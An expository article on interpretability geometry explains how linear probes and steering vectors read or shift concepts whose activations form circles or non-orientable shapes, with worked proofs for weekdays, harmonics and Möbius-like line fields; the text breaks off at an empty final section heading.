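# Circular and non-orientable concepts in neural networks: what a single direction can and cannot read or steer

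## Background: directions, probes, steering and the shapes of concepts

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Many of its methods assume that a concept, such as the truth of a statement or the politeness of a reply, corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. If so, researchers can measure the concept by how far the network's internal state lies along that direction, and can strengthen or weaken it by moving the state forwards or backwards along the same line. Some concepts fit this assumption badly. The days of the week return to Monday after seven steps and an angle returns to zero after a full turn, but a straight line never returns to its starting point. In a few mathematical structures, going all the way around also reverses the sign.

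### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. An activation is the vector of d numbers at one layer and one token position. It is a point in d-dimensional space, where d is usually in the thousands. Most work on language models uses the residual stream, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines as the representation that passes from one transformer layer to the next.

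A linear probe scores an activation x with a weighted sum of its coordinates, s = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a constant. To train one, a researcher collects texts with known labels, such as harmful and harmless, runs them through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and adjusts w and b until the score predicts the label. For yes-or-no labels the usual procedure is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1 and penalises confident mistakes most heavily. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) treats this as the baseline for monitoring a model through its activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind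 it tests scores every token of a prompt at a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, averages the scores, and raises a flag when the average passes a threshold.

The score depends only on an activation's projection onto the line along w, so two activations that differ only at right angles to w get the same score, however far apart they are. A probe with one output therefore reads only a single direction. A probe with two outputs can recover a position in a plane. A circular probe, for example, predicts the cosine of an angle with one output and its sine with the other.

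Probes add little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calculates the amount for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the model. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes, which were more elaborate than a weighted sum, performed about as well as a prompted language model with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, and Google has put probes of this family into Gemini. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) put the saving in compute at six orders of magnitude. However, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations,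 compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor, so they recommend probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases on.

### Steering vectors

Steering changes these same activations while the model runs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a simple method that runs two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", through the model and subtracts one activation from the other at a chosen layer. It then adds the difference to the model's activations while the model generates other text.

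One pair of prompts makes for a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds. Each of their pairs consists of the same multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows a behaviour and once in the letter that shows its opposite. With N pairs, and a⁺ and a⁻ for the two activations at the answer letter, the steering vector is

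v = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ).

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v points from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. During generation, the researchers add a multiple of v at every token position after the prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the corrigibility vector (corrigibility here means agreeing to changes people propose to the model) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had much less effect on the same test, with an average probability of 0.63 without steering and 0.60 with the vector added. Large multiples of v degraded the text.

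Making such a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor, whereas fine-tuning the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Steering also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so an operator can switch it off at once, which *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) counts as an advantage. The difference of averages remains a common choice, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses it because it is simple and well supported.

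The same difference of averages can also serve as a probe. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that, for telling true statements from false ones, this direction classified about as accurately as logistic regression and had more influence on the model's output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows why a probe and a steering vector are nevertheless different things. Suppose someone rewrites the activations in new units that double every value of one coordinate. A steering vector is a displacement, so its entry for that coordinate also doubles, while a probe's weight for that coordinate has to halve to keep the score the same. Although both are lists of d numbers, a direction that reads a concept well will not necessarily steer it well.

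Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting activations on the first two or three of these directions is the standard way to look for a shape in thousands of dimensions. Sometimes the first direction lines up with the difference between two groups' averages. For example, Anthropic extracted vectors for 275 personas from three open-weights models and found that the first direction lined up with the difference between the default assistant and the other personas.

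### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis underlies these methods. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current form to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. ("Feature" here means roughly "concept".) The survey counts 2 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method and do not test it.

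The 2022 wording allows two readings. On the one-line reading, each concept lies along a single line, and its strength is a position on that line. On the flat-subspace reading, each concept lies in some low-dimensional flat subspace, which might be a line, a plane or something slightly larger, and the activation is a sum of such parts. A circle separates the two. Its points have the form

x(θ) = c + r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v),

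where c is the centre, r the radius, and u and v two perpendicular directions of length one. Every point lies in one plane, as the flat-subspace reading requires, and no line contains them all.

Researchers drew this distinction clearly only in 2024. An early version of *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) had presented circles for weekdays and months in language models as a challenge to the hypothesis. Chris Olah, one of the 2022 authors, replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original definition had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, which means that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling up. Olah thought the second claim was by far the deeper one, because most interpretability work could adapt with little change if some features had several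 dimensions, but the field would have to start again if features did not add and scale. Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction. Their final version describes the circles as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

Olah's note also includes a point in defence of single directions. Scaling one point on a circle of weekdays, such as Tuesday, up and down gives a ray with a fixed meaning, "Tuesday, more or less strongly". Someone who only wants to know whether a text is about Tuesday can therefore still look for one direction. But no single line represents the weekday as a whole, which is a variable with seven values in a cycle.

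The flat-subspace reading risks being trivial, because any two unrelated concepts span a plane. To exclude such cases, Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, but a circle does not, because under any rotation, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

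Whether a concept lies on a line can also depend on how researchers label it. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for "black or white" on each square reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99%. A linear probe may therefore fail because the concept has a complicated shape, or only because the network encodes a related concept instead. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

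### Four shapes

As a concept's value changes, the corresponding activations trace out a shape. The shape is a manifold if it looks flat when viewed closely enough. Topology studies the properties of shapes that survive bending and stretching without cutting or gluing.

A line segment suits an ordered quantity such as age, whose lowest and highest values are far apart. A circle has no ends, so it suits values that repeat, such as weekdays, months, compass headings and the time on a clock.

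A torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, can represent two angles that vary independently, such as the time of day and the time of year. Going through a full day while holding the time of year fixed traces one loop on the torus, and going through a full year while holding the time of day at noon traces another. Neither loop can be deformed into the other.

A Möbius band is a strip of paper whose ends are glued together after a half-twist. The grain of a plank, an axis with no preferred direction, gives an everyday example. The possible angles of the grain form a circle that closes after 180 degrees, because an axis turned that far is the same axis again. If we also record a signed position along the grain, the angles and positions together form a Möbius band. When we mark one end of the grain as positive and turn the plank through 180 degrees, the grain lies as it did at the start, but the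 positive mark is at the opposite end. So no rule that varies smoothly with the angle can choose the positive end consistently.

These shapes are continuous, but seven weekdays give only seven points, which do not make a circle even if they all lie on one. The stronger claim, that the representation itself is a circle, needs evidence from between the points. Olah suggests, for example, an activation for midnight on Tuesday that falls between those for Tuesday and Wednesday.

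### Curved, closed and non-orientable

Discussions of "non-linear" concepts often run together three properties.

- **Curved** means that a shape bends in the space around it.
- **Topologically non-trivial** means, for the shapes considered here, that it closes on itself, so that no bending or stretching turns it into a piece of a straight line or a flat sheet.
- **Non-orientable** means that a consistent choice of side or sign cannot survive a trip round every loop.

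A loop in flat space has to bend somewhere, so a shape that closes on itself is also curved. A sign can reverse only on a trip round a loop, so a non-orientable shape must contain one. But a curved shape need not close, and a closed shape can still be orientable. The weekday circle, for example, is curved and closed but orientable, since "towards tomorrow" keeps its meaning all the way round. The torus is orientable too, and the Möbius band is the only one of the four shapes that reverses a sign.

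A curved open line has only the first property, and whether a single direction can order its points depends on how the line bends. If the line is an arc of less than half a circle, one well-chosen direction still puts all the points in the right order. If the arc is longer than half a circle, no direction in its plane does. A coil shaped like a spring can turn many times, and the direction of its axis still orders every point.

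Curvature alone can make straight-line distances misleading, even when a concept doesn't form a loop. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they computed a centroid, the average activation over all prompts with that answer. The centroids for weekdays and months formed loops, and those for letters and ages formed open curves. They then compared distances between centroids with distances between the model's output probabilities, measured along a curve fitted to the outputs. Distances along the activation curve matched closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for ages. Straight-line distances matched worst for ages, with a correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.89 for weekdays,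 even though ages have the simpler topology. A poor straight-line match therefore doesn't show that a concept forms a loop.

A concept's shape matters for steering as well as reading. With several classes, linear steering moves an activation along the straight line from one class centroid, h₀, towards another, h₁, following (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁ as t goes from 0 to 1. If the shape is curved, this line leaves the region where the model's natural activations lie, and Wurgaft and colleagues argue that researchers should look for the right geometry before they look for the right direction. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering doesn't need perfect linearity, only places in the network where adding a vector has a predictable effect, and such places seem to be common. The two groups differ on whether a concept's shape prevents a single direction from reading or steering it, or only makes reading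 and steering less precise. Both could be right about different concepts, or about different demands on the same concept.

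## Proofs for the circle: what one direction loses and what it keeps

When activations form a perfect circle, we can prove most of what a single direction can and cannot do with elementary mathematics. The answer depends on whether the concept can take any value around the circle, like an angle, or only a few, like the day of the week.

### One number cannot follow an angle

Suppose a readout f assigns one number to each point of a circle. Suppose also that f is continuous, so that its value never jumps as the angle changes. Compare each point with the one opposite:

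g(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°).

After half a turn the two points have swapped places, so g(180°) = f(180°) − f(360°) = f(180°) − f(0°) = −g(0°). If g(0°) is zero, f has the same value at 0° and 180°. Otherwise g has opposite signs at 0° and 180°. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero, so g is zero at some angle in between. In both cases, f has the same value at two opposite points.

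The proof doesn't use linearity, so it applies to any neural network with one output that is built from the usual continuous operations, as well as to a linear probe. Only a readout with a jump can avoid the tie. For example, a readout could report the angle as a number from 0 to 360. Every point then has its own number, but two nearly identical activations on either side of the jump from 360 back to 0 get numbers at opposite ends of the scale.

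For a linear probe the loss is easy to describe exactly. Putting the circle x(θ) = c + r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v) into the score s = w·x + b gives

s(θ) = s₀ + rA cos(θ − φ),

where s₀ is the score at the centre, A is the length of the part of w that lies in the circle's plane, and φ is the angle at which that part points. The score depends on how far θ is from φ and not on which side it lies. A direction that points at Monday therefore measures closeness to Monday, but gives Sunday and Tuesday the same score. It is also nearly blind to small changes close to φ. Moving 10 degrees away from φ lowers the cosine by only 0.015, whereas the same move starting 90 degrees away changes it by 0.17.

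A second direction fixes both problems. Projecting x − c onto u and v and dividing by r gives cos θ and sin θ, which together determine the angle. The pair is equally sensitive to θ everywhere on the circle, because the cosine changes at a rate of −sin θ and the sine at a rate of cos θ, and the squares of these rates add up to 1. Any two non-parallel directions in the plane will work, even if they are not perpendicular, because cos θ and sin θ can be computed from the projections onto them.

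### The Borsuk–Ulam theorem and the number of dimensions

The tie between opposite points is the simplest case of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which Karol Borsuk proved in 1933. Sⁿ is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in n + 1 dimensions, so S¹ is the circle and S² is the surface of an ordinary ball. Under this theorem, every continuous map from Sⁿ to n numbers gives the same n numbers to some pair of opposite points. *Topological Bounds on the Dimension of Orthogonal Representations of Graphs* (Haviv, 2018) also gives the equivalent statement that a continuous map must output more than n numbers if it gives different values to the two points in every opposite pair of Sⁿ. A continuous map therefore needs two numbers to distinguish opposite points on a circle, and three to distinguish opposite directions in three-dimensional space, which form S². Latitude and longitude identify each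 direction with only two numbers, but longitude jumps at the date line, so that map is not continuous.

Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine (2024), in *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces*, turn this into a lower bound on the number of dimensions a linear classifier needs. In their setup, each yes-or-no question about points on Sⁿ has its own direction. Points well towards that direction are positive, points well away from it are negative, and points in the band between have no label. A representation maps the sphere into d dimensions, where a linear classifier must answer each question with an error rate of at most α. If the map is continuous and α is below one half, d must be at least n + 1.

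With n dimensions or fewer, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem gives a point x that lands in the same place as −x. The question whose direction is x has different right answers at these two points, but any classifier must give both the same answer. If the test uses only these two points, equally often, the classifier is therefore wrong half the time. For the circle, n = 1, so we again need at least two dimensions.

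Continuity matters more on larger spheres. Without assuming it, Chornomaz and colleagues could prove only that d is at least the smaller of (1 − α)/α and n + 1, so for an error rate of 10% their bound never exceeds 9. They conjectured that the required d grows without limit as n grows. Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026) have since proved this in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, showing that d must grow at least in proportion to √(n/log n) for any fixed error rate below one half.

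Chornomaz and colleagues show that a random linear map to d dimensions gets any given labelled point wrong with probability at most 4e^(−d/72), regardless of n. About 430 dimensions are therefore enough for a 1% error rate on a sphere of any dimension. When n is larger than that, each such map still merges some opposite points, but data fixed before the map is chosen will seldom fall on the pairs where merging causes errors. Using a random map doesn't save any dimensions on a circle, because a circle has so few to begin with.

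Chornomaz and colleagues' main theorem gives a minimum for the number of parameters a learner needs. The VC dimension of a family of yes-or-no rules is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. They prove that if a method learns such a family by minimising convex (bowl-shaped) losses over d parameters, and does reliably better than guessing, then d is at least the VC dimension. In the proof, they treat a set of labelled examples and the same set with every label flipped as opposite points on a sphere. A rule with error rate e on one has error rate 1 − e on the other, so no rule beats chance on both. The two sets therefore share no good parameter settings. An extension of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem to convex sets shows that some opposite pair would have to share one if d were smaller than the VC dimension.

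Rules of the form "the day falls in this unbroken run of days" have a VC dimension of three because they can label any three weekdays in all eight ways but cannot pick out alternate members of a set of four. Learning them therefore takes at least three parameters. A linear probe in the plane has exactly three (two weights and a constant), while a fixed one-number readout followed by an adjustable scale and threshold has only two.

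### Seven days on a heptagon

A single direction can still distinguish the weekdays, because they occupy only seven points on the circle. In an idealized model, the days are the corners of a regular heptagon of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and each following day 360/7 ≈ 51.43 degrees further on. Two days have the same projection onto a direction only if it points exactly halfway between them or exactly opposite that halfway point. Such directions occur about every 25.71 degrees, and any direction between them gives all seven days different projections.

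The best directions lie midway between two adjacent directions that give some days equal scores, for example 12.86 degrees from Monday towards Tuesday. The scores are then 0.97 for Monday, 0.78 for Tuesday, 0.43 for Sunday, 0 for Wednesday, −0.43 for Saturday, −0.78 for Thursday and −0.97 for Friday. Someone with this list could recover the day from its score without error.

However, the order is scrambled, with Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday. The smallest gap between two days' values is about 0.19, compared with a distance of 2 sin(180°/7) ≈ 0.87 between neighbouring days in the plane. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affected the activation in every direction, about 17% of Mondays would score closer to Tuesday's value than to Monday's. With both coordinates, choosing the nearest corner would fail about once in 70,000 times.

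As the number of values n grows, the smallest gap between their projections onto the best line shrinks roughly as 1/n², while the distance between neighbours on the circle shrinks only as 1/n. For the twelve months, the gap is about 0.09 and the distance about 0.52. A single direction can therefore separate a finite set of values, though with narrow margins and without preserving their order around the circle, whereas separating all values of a continuous angle is strictly impossible.

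### What one threshold can separate

Most monitors only need a yes-or-no answer. In the plane, a linear probe with a threshold outputs "yes" on one side of a straight line. A line cuts a circle into two arcs, so the probe can pick out any run of consecutive days, as well as no days or all seven, but no other set. A run can start on any of the seven days and last from one to six days, which gives 42 runs and a total of 44 sets. Seven days have 2⁷ = 128 possible labellings, so such a probe can produce about a third of them. If the direction is fixed in advance and only the threshold and the choice of side can vary, the total drops to 14.

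"Saturday or Sunday" is among the 44, but "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" is not. The answers to the second question change six times around the week, while a run of days has only two changes. Flipping one day's answer removes at most two changes, so any unbroken run must be wrong on at least two days. The best threshold gets five of the seven days right, for example by answering "yes" from Monday to Friday, while always answering "no" gets four.

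Even a possible labelling can have little room for error. To isolate one value out of n, the best direction points straight at it. That value scores 1 and its two neighbours score cos(2π/n), so the gap is

1 − cos(2π/n).

This gap is 0.38 for days, 0.13 for months and 0.0055 for the sixty minutes of an hour. Longer runs are easier to read. A run of ℓ values has a gap of 2 sin(ℓπ/n) sin(π/n), which is 0.68 for the weekend. A probe for "weekend" therefore has almost twice the gap of a probe for "Sunday", even though both read the same circle.

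### More harmonics

So far the representation has been one cosine and one sine, which complete one turn per week. A network can add harmonics, which are pairs cos(mθ) and sin(mθ) that complete m turns per week. Networks trained on modular arithmetic use several of these pairs. Each added pair adds two dimensions. The path is still a closed loop, but it no longer lies in a plane.

Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, work out what this buys. Their own subject is networks that attach many labels to one input, such as diagnosis codes to a clinical note. There the labels have fixed weight vectors and the input varies, while here the days have fixed positions and the probe varies, but the algebra is the same. They use a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965. If n points have D coordinates each, counting a constant coordinate for the threshold, and no D of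 the points are linearly dependent, then the number of labellings a linear classifier can produce is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, D−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For one harmonic D is 3, which gives 2 × (1 + 6 + 15) = 44, as before.

| Harmonics | Dimensions | Separable labellings of seven days | Most separate runs of "yes" days |
|---|---|---|---|
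| 1 | 2 | 44 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 114 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 128 | 3 |

Grivas and colleagues also prove that one threshold on the first k harmonics can produce exactly the labellings that change at most 2k times around the circle. "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" changes six times, so it is among the 14 labellings that need the third harmonic.

It follows that k harmonics can pick out any k values, however scattered. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, uses the same curve for models that match images with captions, and derives the limit from Radon's theorem, by which any N + 2 points in N dimensions can be divided into two groups that no flat boundary separates. In the plane, where N + 2 is four, the line from Monday to Thursday crosses the line from Tuesday to Saturday, so no threshold can separate the first pair from the second. In six dimensions the theorem applies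 only to eight or more points, so it does not rule out any grouping of the seven days of the week.

With three harmonics of radius 1, all seven days are the same distance apart, √7 ≈ 2.65, and the gap for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" is 1.43. Part of this gap comes from the larger size of the activations, but the gap is still 0.82 after rescaling them to length 1. The gap approaches zero as the third harmonic's radius approaches zero.

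A single direction can now read the days in calendar order, from Monday at the bottom to Sunday at the top, with equal gaps of 0.35. The theorem about opposite points still holds, but its effect now appears between the days. Between Sunday and Monday, the score must fall from Sunday's value back to Monday's, and it passes Thursday's value halfway. An activation midway between Sunday and Monday would therefore read as Thursday, the day on the opposite side of the circle, and a test on only the seven day names would not reveal this.

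Adding values without adding harmonics shrinks the margin. Grivas and colleagues found that, with three or more harmonics and enough labels, some combinations that are possible in theory had so little room that their solver, with a precision of 10⁻⁸, could not find them. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) studies the same trade-off for search engines that store documents as vectors. Picking out any k of n documents takes only 2k + 1 dimensions, but the margin they can guarantee there is (2n)^(−2k) × (2k)^(−1/4), or about 10⁻²⁰ for three documents out of a thousand. For vectors of length 1, the largest possible margin is of order 1/√k, and getting close to it takes on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. This is still small compared with the thousands of dimensions in a language model. Bangachev and colleagues emphasise margin because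 a separation without it is too brittle to use, and changing a few pixels of an image can flip the result.

### Setting a day and advancing it

For steering, the circle creates a different problem. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for "one day later" and follows the usual recipe, which averages the differences between paired activations. With hₖ for the activation of day k, the seven differences are

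(h_Tue − h_Mon) + (h_Wed − h_Tue) + … + (h_Mon − h_Sun) = 0.

Every day appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the average is zero. With real activations, the average would be a little noise, and scaling it up to a useful length would only amplify that noise.

Leaving out the step from Sunday to Monday makes the average worse, because the other six differences average to (h_Sun − h_Mon)/6, which points from Monday back to Sunday.

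Adding a single vector a cannot move every day exactly to the next. If it did, seven additions would bring Monday back to itself, so 7a = 0 and a = 0, which moves nothing. On the heptagon, adding a single vector cannot even leave every day nearer to its successor than to any other day. To do so for a given day, a must have a positive component along the circle's forward direction at that day. The seven forward directions add up to zero, so the components of a along them also add up to zero and cannot all be positive.

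We add a vector of length 0.9 in the direction used earlier, 12.86 degrees from Monday, and assign each result to the nearest corner. Friday moves to Saturday, Saturday to Sunday and Sunday to Monday, as intended. But Monday and Tuesday stay where they are, Wednesday moves back to Tuesday, and Thursday moves back to Wednesday. The vector pulls every day towards the same part of the week, and no fixed vector can advance more than three of the seven days.

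That pull can be used to set a value. Adding a vector that points from the centre towards Friday, with a length of more than about 2.25 radii, makes Friday the nearest day whatever the starting day was. The resulting activations lie well outside the circle (Friday itself ends up about 3.25 radii from the centre), and experiments would have to test whether a model still treats them as Friday. If the starting day is known, adding the difference between the target day's activation and the starting day's gives exactly the target activation. A fixed vector can therefore set the day to Friday, but it cannot move every day one day later.

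A rotation can do the latter. Let p = (x − c)·u and q = (x − c)·v be the activation's two coordinates in the plane of the circle. To turn it by an angle α, replace them with

p′ = p cos α − q sin α
q′ = p sin α + q cos α

and leave everything at right angles to the plane unchanged. With α = 360°/7, every day moves to the next, and seven applications restore the original. *Angular Steering* (2025) gives the corresponding matrix for any chosen plane in activation space. Its version turns activations about the origin, so for a circle centred elsewhere one has to subtract c first and add it back afterwards.

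A rotation moves each day by the same distance, 0.87, but in a direction that depends on where the activation already is. A steering vector makes the same change wherever the activation is. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) makes the same point about a network that simulates fluid flow. Its method finds pairs of learned features that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart and rotates each pair, which shifts the timing of the oscillation without changing its strength. Adding to, scaling or clamping the features one at a time cannot preserve the relationship between timing and strength.

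If the representation has several harmonics, each harmonic's plane must be rotated by its own angle. Advancing by one day turns the first harmonic by 51.43 degrees, the second by twice as much and the third by three times as much. Turning only the first would leave an activation in which the first harmonic encodes the new day and the others still encode the old one.

### Which conclusions need a perfect circle

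The two basic obstacles apply to any closed loop, not just a round one. Any continuous one-number readout gives the same value to some pair of points half a cycle apart. The differences from each point to the next also add up to zero if every step is weighted equally.

Two linear directions can read the angle from some loops but not all. They can read it from an ellipse, because scaling the two readouts suitably turns the ellipse back into a circle, and a rotation can steer there after the same correction. But if a loop consists only of the second and third harmonics, no weighted sum of coordinates equals cos θ, even though each angle still has its own point on the loop. A circular probe would fail on this loop, while a non-linear one could succeed, so the failure of a circular probe is weak evidence against a loop.

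The count of 44 labellings depends on the points lying in a plane. It holds for any seven points in a plane with no three on a line, but the positions of the points determine which 44 labellings are possible. For example, no threshold could isolate Wednesday if it were inside the polygon formed by the other days. The numerical gaps (0.19, 0.38 and so on) and the scrambled order in the example require a regular heptagon.

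In a space of thousands of dimensions, the average activations for the seven days will almost always lie slightly off their best-fitting plane. If together they span six dimensions, a linear probe can produce all 128 labellings, just as with three harmonics. A probe that separates "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" from the other days therefore doesn't refute the circle, because it may rely on these small deviations from the plane. Whether it keeps working on new prompts depends on how large the deviations are relative to the noise.

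Some concepts that look circular do not form a closed loop. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines MolmoBot, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The wrist angle would form a circle if the wrist could turn all the way around, but the arm's joints cannot turn that far, and the activations trace an open arc as the wrist rotates. Distance along an open arc is a continuous readout that gives every point a different value, so the argument about opposite points does not apply.

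A concept can also need two directions without being circular. MolmoBot's distance to its target is a quantity with two ends, yet the model represents it along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for distances under 15 centimetres and the other for longer ones. The two readouts form an L when plotted against each other.

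## Proofs and image data for non-orientable concepts

Going once around a circle returns a concept to its starting value. On a non-orientable shape such as the Möbius band, going around a loop can also reverse a sign. If the concept's values form a non-orientable surface, as the possible axes of a rod in space do, a probe only needs more directions. In other cases, the concept has a positive or negative strength, but the direction that represents it changes with the context and is reversed after a loop of contexts. No continuous readout with a single output can then recover the sign in every context.

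### Axes and other unsigned values

The unit vectors x and −x along an unmarked rod describe the same alignment. Suppose a network stores one of these vectors, with either sign, and the output of a linear probe, w·x + b, must be positive when the rod lies along a direction a and negative when it lies perpendicular to a. Then w·a + b and −w·a + b must both be positive, and adding them gives 2b > 0. For a perpendicular direction e, w·e + b and −w·e + b must both be negative, and adding them gives 2b < 0. These conditions contradict each other, so no linear probe can satisfy both.

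Products of two coordinates solve the problem, because a product does not change when both factors reverse. These products are the entries of the matrix xxᵀ. For a rod in a plane at angle t, x = (cos t, sin t), and the entries are

cos² t = (1 + cos 2t)/2, sin² t = (1 − cos 2t)/2, cos t sin t = (sin 2t)/2.

Reading the products therefore amounts to doubling the angle. Doubling also works for the orientation of an edge in an image, if we ignore which side is brighter. Orientations of 10° and 170° are only 20° apart, but their ordinary average is 90°, perpendicular to the correct answer. Doubling the angles gives 20° and 340°, whose midpoint on the circle is 0°, and halving that gives the correct orientation, 0°. Undirected axes in a plane therefore form an orientable circle, and two directions are enough to read it.

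Axes in three-dimensional space form a non-orientable surface called the projective plane. With x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), four numbers identify an axis:

x₁² − x₂², x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃.

The first two numbers give the length and doubled angle of the pair (x₁, x₂), so they determine that pair up to a common sign. Whichever sign we choose, the last two numbers give the matching x₃. If x₁ and x₂ are both zero, the rod lies along the third coordinate axis. Three numbers are not enough, because no closed non-orientable surface fits into three-dimensional space without crossing itself, as *Learning Tangent Bundles and Characteristic Classes with Autoencoder Atlases* (Paluzo-Hidalgo and Ike, 2026) points out. A direction with its sign needs only three numbers, so ignoring the sign requires an extra dimension.

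The Klein bottle also fits into four dimensions. Like a torus, it has two angles, u and v, but after a full turn of u the angle v comes back as −v. Paluzo-Hidalgo and Ike use the coordinates

((4 + cos v) cos u, (4 + cos v) sin u, sin v cos(u/2), sin v sin(u/2)).

A full turn of u changes the sign of both cos(u/2) and sin(u/2). Replacing v with −v changes the sign of sin v, so the sign changes cancel and the last two coordinates return to their original values. The Möbius band needs only three dimensions because it has an edge. It appears wherever the order of two points on a circle doesn't matter, as with the two numbers in a modular sum.

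Whether linear probes can read such a concept depends on what the network stores. Four linear probes can read any axis in space if the activations contain the products, but if they contain only x, the probe has to compute the products itself. A full quadratic probe on 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million weights, so it would help to find the few relevant dimensions first. Plots can also mislead. *From Loops to Klein Bottles* notes that a two- or three-dimensional plot from principal component analysis cannot show a Klein bottle accurately, because the surface does not fit in three dimensions without crossing itself.

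### A direction that comes back negated

Now let c be a context that changes gradually from 0° to 360° and ends where it began. Suppose that a concept of strength s adds s·w(c) to the activation, with

w(c) = (cos(c/2), sin(c/2)).

This direction is (1, 0) at 0°, (0, 1) at 180° and (−1, 0) at 360°. The context and the line along which the concept lies are the same at 360° as at 0°, but the sign we followed has reversed. Mathematicians call an assignment of a line to every context a line field, and this one is non-orientable. The plank described earlier is an example, where c is twice the angle of the grain and s is the signed position along the grain.

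In context c, a fixed probe p responds to one unit of the concept with p·w(c). If this response is r at 0°, it is −r at 360°. The response changes continuously, so it must be zero in at least one context, where the probe's score stays the same however strong the concept is. Similarly, a fixed steering vector has no component along the concept's line in at least one context.

A probe of length 1 at angle φ has response cos(c/2 − φ), which is zero in exactly one context on the loop. The absolute value of the response is below 0.1 on only about 6% of the loop and above 0.7 on half of it, so a researcher who tests a handful of contexts could easily miss the one where the response is zero.

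A probe that varies continuously with the context and returns to itself after the loop doesn't help, because its response still changes sign between 0° and 360°. A non-linear probe doesn't help either. For any continuous readout with one output, let g(c) be its value for strength +s minus its value for −s in context c. Going round the loop swaps the two activations, so g(360°) = −g(0°). Since g is continuous, it must be zero in some context, and there the readout gives the same number for +s and −s.

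Reversing sign around a loop is a stricter condition than flipping between two contexts. The direction v(c) = (cos c, sin c) points the opposite way after half a loop but returns unchanged after a full one. A fixed probe does worse on this field than on the non-orientable one, because it cannot detect the concept in two contexts and reads the wrong sign in half of all contexts. But a probe that turns with v(c) reads the concept correctly everywhere. Truth directions that flip between two kinds of prompt could be orientable or non-orientable, and telling which requires following them around a loop.

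Consistent labels further limit when a line field can be non-orientable. Suppose researchers label statements as true or false in every context and take the difference between the two class averages. The difference is the same at 360° as at 0° because the prompts are the same. If it changes continuously and is never zero, following it around the full circle cannot turn it into its negative. A non-orientable line field therefore requires either a concept whose two ends have no consistent labels, like the ends of the plank, or a labelled direction that jumps or vanishes somewhere.

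We can test for a reversal with a finite number of contexts by choosing a unit vector on each line, with either sign, and multiplying the signs of the dot products between neighbours around the loop. Changing the sign of one vector changes two of the factors, so the product does not depend on our choices. For w(c) at eight equally spaced contexts, seven dot products are 0.92 and the last is −0.92, so the product of the signs is −1. However, three unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space also give −1 about half the time, so the result is meaningful only if neighbouring lines are close together.

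### Recovering the sign, and what it costs

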